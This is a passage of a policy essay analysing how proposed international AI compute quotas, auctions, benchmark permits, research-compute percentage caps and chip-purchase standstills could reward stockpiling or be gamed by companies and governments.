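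Negotiators could let a new chip inherit the date of an old one that inspectors have seen destroyed. One of Nvidia's best current chips equals about four H100s, so if it replaced one H100, only a quarter of it should inherit the old date. With the rest at quarter weight, the new chip would count as 1.75 H100-equivalents, instead of one if all of it were discounted. But this would make worn-out chips worth money, and owners would keep them or sell them to companies that needed an early date.

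The rule has to specify whether a resold chip keeps its original purchase date or takes the new owner's. If it takes the new owner's, a company that buys an old data centre loses most of the quota that came with it. The buyer could avoid this by acquiring the company that owns the chips, or by producing a lease showing that it had controlled them since 2026. If the chip keeps its original date, old chips sell at a premium. In the freeze example, a full-weight chip brings quota worth 2c and a quarter-weight chip 0.5c, so a buyer would pay up to 1.5c more for an old chip than for a new one of equal power. Sales between parties would only move quota around, but parties could also buy old chips from countries outside the agreement. A chip from outside should therefore be dated from when it was brought in.

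The simplest protection against false invoices is to base the discount on the date of manufacture, which doesn't change when a chip is sold. If the discount depends on the purchase date instead, its form affects how much a buyer can gain from a false invoice. With a sharp cut-off, backdating an invoice by one day, from 1 January to 31 December, can make a chip count in full instead of not at all. If a chip's weight falls evenly to zero over two years, backdating by a month gains only 4% of a chip, though backdating by long enough would still be worthwhile.

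### Basing only part of the quota on chips

A mixed formula puts a weight α on holdings and the rest on something else:

quota = C × (α × h/K + (1 − α) × z),

where z is the party's share by the other measure. An extra chip now brings α(C/K)(1 − s), so the break-even α is the same as the break-even w, 0.56 for the small holder. But α applies to old and new chips alike. Setting it at a half halves the reward for buying however fast the industry grows, and nobody has to prove when a chip was bought.

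The difficulty is agreeing on z. With α at a half and the remainder split equally, the holders of 90 and 10 would get quotas of 35 and 15 instead of 45 and 5. If the two holders were the United States and China and the remainder were divided by population, the quotas would be about 27 and 23. A government with the nine-to-one lead that Parrack describes would be unlikely to accept either split.

Negotiators could avoid this by letting z be each party's share on a past date. If nobody rushed, the quotas would still be 45 and 5, but a chip bought late would add half as much to its buyer's quota as before. A fast-growing company would get some credit for its growth, whereas a formula using only the past date would give it none. This seems the most promising of the mixed formulas, although it needs old records and a credible date.

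Other measures can be manipulated too. Population is hard to inflate, but a government can overstate its economic output or build power stations to win a share based on electricity. OPEC's members had eight criteria and couldn't agree on how to weight them. If part of a cap is divided equally among companies, they have an incentive to split. For example, if ten companies share half of a cap of 50 equally, each gets 2.5 from that half, but a company that splits in two gets about 4.5 in total.

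### Auctions

In an auction, α is zero, so owning chips brings no quota. Economic theory suggests that companies otherwise behave much as they would if they got free permits based only on the past. Harrison and colleagues explain that using a permit costs a company the permit's price either way, because the company could have sold it. This similarity holds only if markets are competitive and later behaviour can't change the allocation. An auction's advantage in dealing with stockpiling is that it has no baseline for anyone to raise or dispute.

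The hard part of auctioning permits is deciding who gets the revenue. If a permit to run one H100-equivalent sold for $5,000 a year, as in the earlier example, a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents would raise $250 billion a year. If governments divided that money by chip holdings, an extra chip would earn cash instead of quota, and the rush to buy chips would return at full strength. Harrison and colleagues noted that European governments would have to settle how to split the revenue if they pooled their auctions. Rival governments would find that harder, and each might also subsidize its own companies' bids or buy permits just to keep them from the other side.

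Christoph proposes permits only for high-stakes training runs, and warns that developers may split up their work to stay below the threshold. To deter this, he would use random audits and rising penalties rather than monitor every run.

### Benchmarks

The benchmarks that Bornstein and Bedi prefer don't reward idle chips, but they do reward computing. Bornstein and Bedi set

permits = operations × benchmark × assistance factor,

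where the benchmark is a standard number of watts per operation and the assistance factor adjusts for special cases. They suggest that regulators could measure operations as a two-year rolling average, as the EU does with industrial output. Their paper has a proof that companies would run fewer operations under the scheme than without it.

The proof treats a company's permits as fixed, whereas the formula gives it more permits when it computes more. Suppose an operation costs a to run and the permits it uses cost b. In the proof, each extra operation costs a + b. If the operation also earns a fraction r of the permits it uses, the real cost is

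a + b(1 − r).

A company at the benchmark, with an assistance factor of one, has an r of 1. Its cost is a, the same as with no scheme, so the scheme gives it no reason to cut back. A company that uses 20% less power than the benchmark has an r of 1.25. If b is more than four times a, it makes money on every pointless calculation. A rolling average would delay the extra permits but not remove them.

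The formula can also penalise efficiency, because a company that did the same work with fewer operations would receive fewer permits. Yet Bornstein and Bedi admire the Chinese developer DeepSeek for designing models that need fewer operations. Regulators could remove the reward for extra computing by basing permits on output from years that have already ended. They could also scale everyone's permits to a fixed total, as Harrison and colleagues do with an adjustment factor. Companies would then compete for shares by running calculations instead of buying chips.

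### A limit on the share used for research

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) describes Larsen and Dean's limit on research that makes models more capable as a percentage cap. The amount of permitted research therefore grows with a company's total compute.

At 15%, this is a proportional freeze with γ at 0.15 and a new count every reporting period, so the reward for buying chips never ends. Earning that reward also costs little, because a company can use the other 85% of its new chips to serve paying customers.

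A rough model of software progress gives an idea of the size of the reward. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With labour unchanged, a company that cuts the share of its compute that it spends on research from 64% to 15% slows to about 52% of its former speed. If it then doubles its chips, it speeds up by 37%. It needs about 4.3 times as many chips to regain its original research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a company growing that fast would reach that point in roughly a year. Without the limit, it would by then be using about four times as much compute for research. The limit therefore slows the company's research but doesn't hold it at a fixed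 level.

Companies would also have reason to enlarge the total used to calculate the percentage. Larsen and Dean include idle compute in their example of a company's disclosure, and their definition covers new racks that haven't started work. If the limit applied to that whole total, a company with 100,000 chips could buy another 20,000, leave them switched off, and raise its research allowance from 15,000 to 18,000. Regulators should leave idle chips out of the total. A research company with 100,000 chips could gain more by merging with a cloud company that had 900,000. Its allowance might rise to 150,000, unless the rules kept the cloud company's ordinary business separate.

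The more familiar way to cheat is to hide research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also finds them fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean worry most about companies that do research on outside compute or label their research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work as capabilities research because they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must verify both how much compute a company has and how the company uses it.

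Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against companies trying to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% limit could be using 21%.

Economic models of the policy can easily leave out the incentive to buy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers, with most of the safety work done early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. But Gan treats the company's growing stock of compute as already committed, so the model can't show whether a limit on shares would make the company buy more.

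A limit on research compute would remove the incentive to stockpile. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below it, and a separate cap on individual training runs. It also suggests letting the caps rise over time at a rate that governments adjust. If every company were limited to 50,000 chips for research, a company that already had 50,000 could not do more research by buying more. However, small companies could still grow up to the cap, large ones could split in two to get a second cap, and a cap based on company size would bring back the incentive to stockpile.

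A simpler fix is to combine the percentage with a rule that doesn't depend on chip numbers, such as a deployment lag like the waiting period Amodei wants in law. In their post, elifland and romeo favour combining the two if politics allows, because the percentage slows research immediately and the lag has more lasting effects.

### Stopping purchases while negotiators talk

Negotiators could also ask everyone to stop buying chips until there is an agreed formula. A standstill would keep any country from doubling its stock during the talks, which would protect a cutoff date set in the past.

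The pauses proposed so far would not do this. Lifland and colleagues suggest a pause on improving models as a stopgap, during which companies might have to use all their compute to serve customers. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. Both measures restrict what companies do with their chips, but a company could keep buying more throughout. If a quota based on holdings followed, the pause would have given companies more time to stockpile.

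A standstill would be easier to police at the factories than among thousands of buyers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that AI depends on a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Taiwan and South Korea would have to take part, and China would have to let inspectors into its own factories. The standstill would also have to take effect as soon as governments announced it, or buyers would rush to buy during the notice period.

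Chips already in production, about 18 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, also need a rule. If factories finished and delivered them, the world's stock would grow by a third during the supposed standstill, and most of the new chips would go to American owners. If factories stopped partway, they might ruin some of the wafers. A compromise would be to finish the chips, record who owns them, and keep them in sealed warehouses without yet deciding how they count towards holdings. Unfinished data centres need a similar rule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete, so more of them will be under way at any given time as the industry grows.

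Somebody would have to bear the cost, because buyers would otherwise spend around $320 billion on chips in the first half of 2027, and suppliers who lost that income would want compensation. A ban on purchases alone would let factories keep working, but 32 million H100-equivalents might pile up with the makers by July. When the ban ended, buyers could install them as fast as they had buildings and power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if developers can largely catch up to where they would have been, and if the restriction either ends suddenly or people evade it. A production stop would limit how much they could catch up, because factories can't quickly make up six months of output. If production continued, governments could release the stored chips gradually.

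Neither government is close to agreeing to any of this. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even the executive who proposed pacing concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be unachievable. A standstill would stop China's share from shrinking under export controls, so China would have little reason to hurry the talks, and the United States would probably insist on an end date. If that date arrived without an agreement, both sides would resume buying, having spent the last weeks of the standstill placing orders for the day after.
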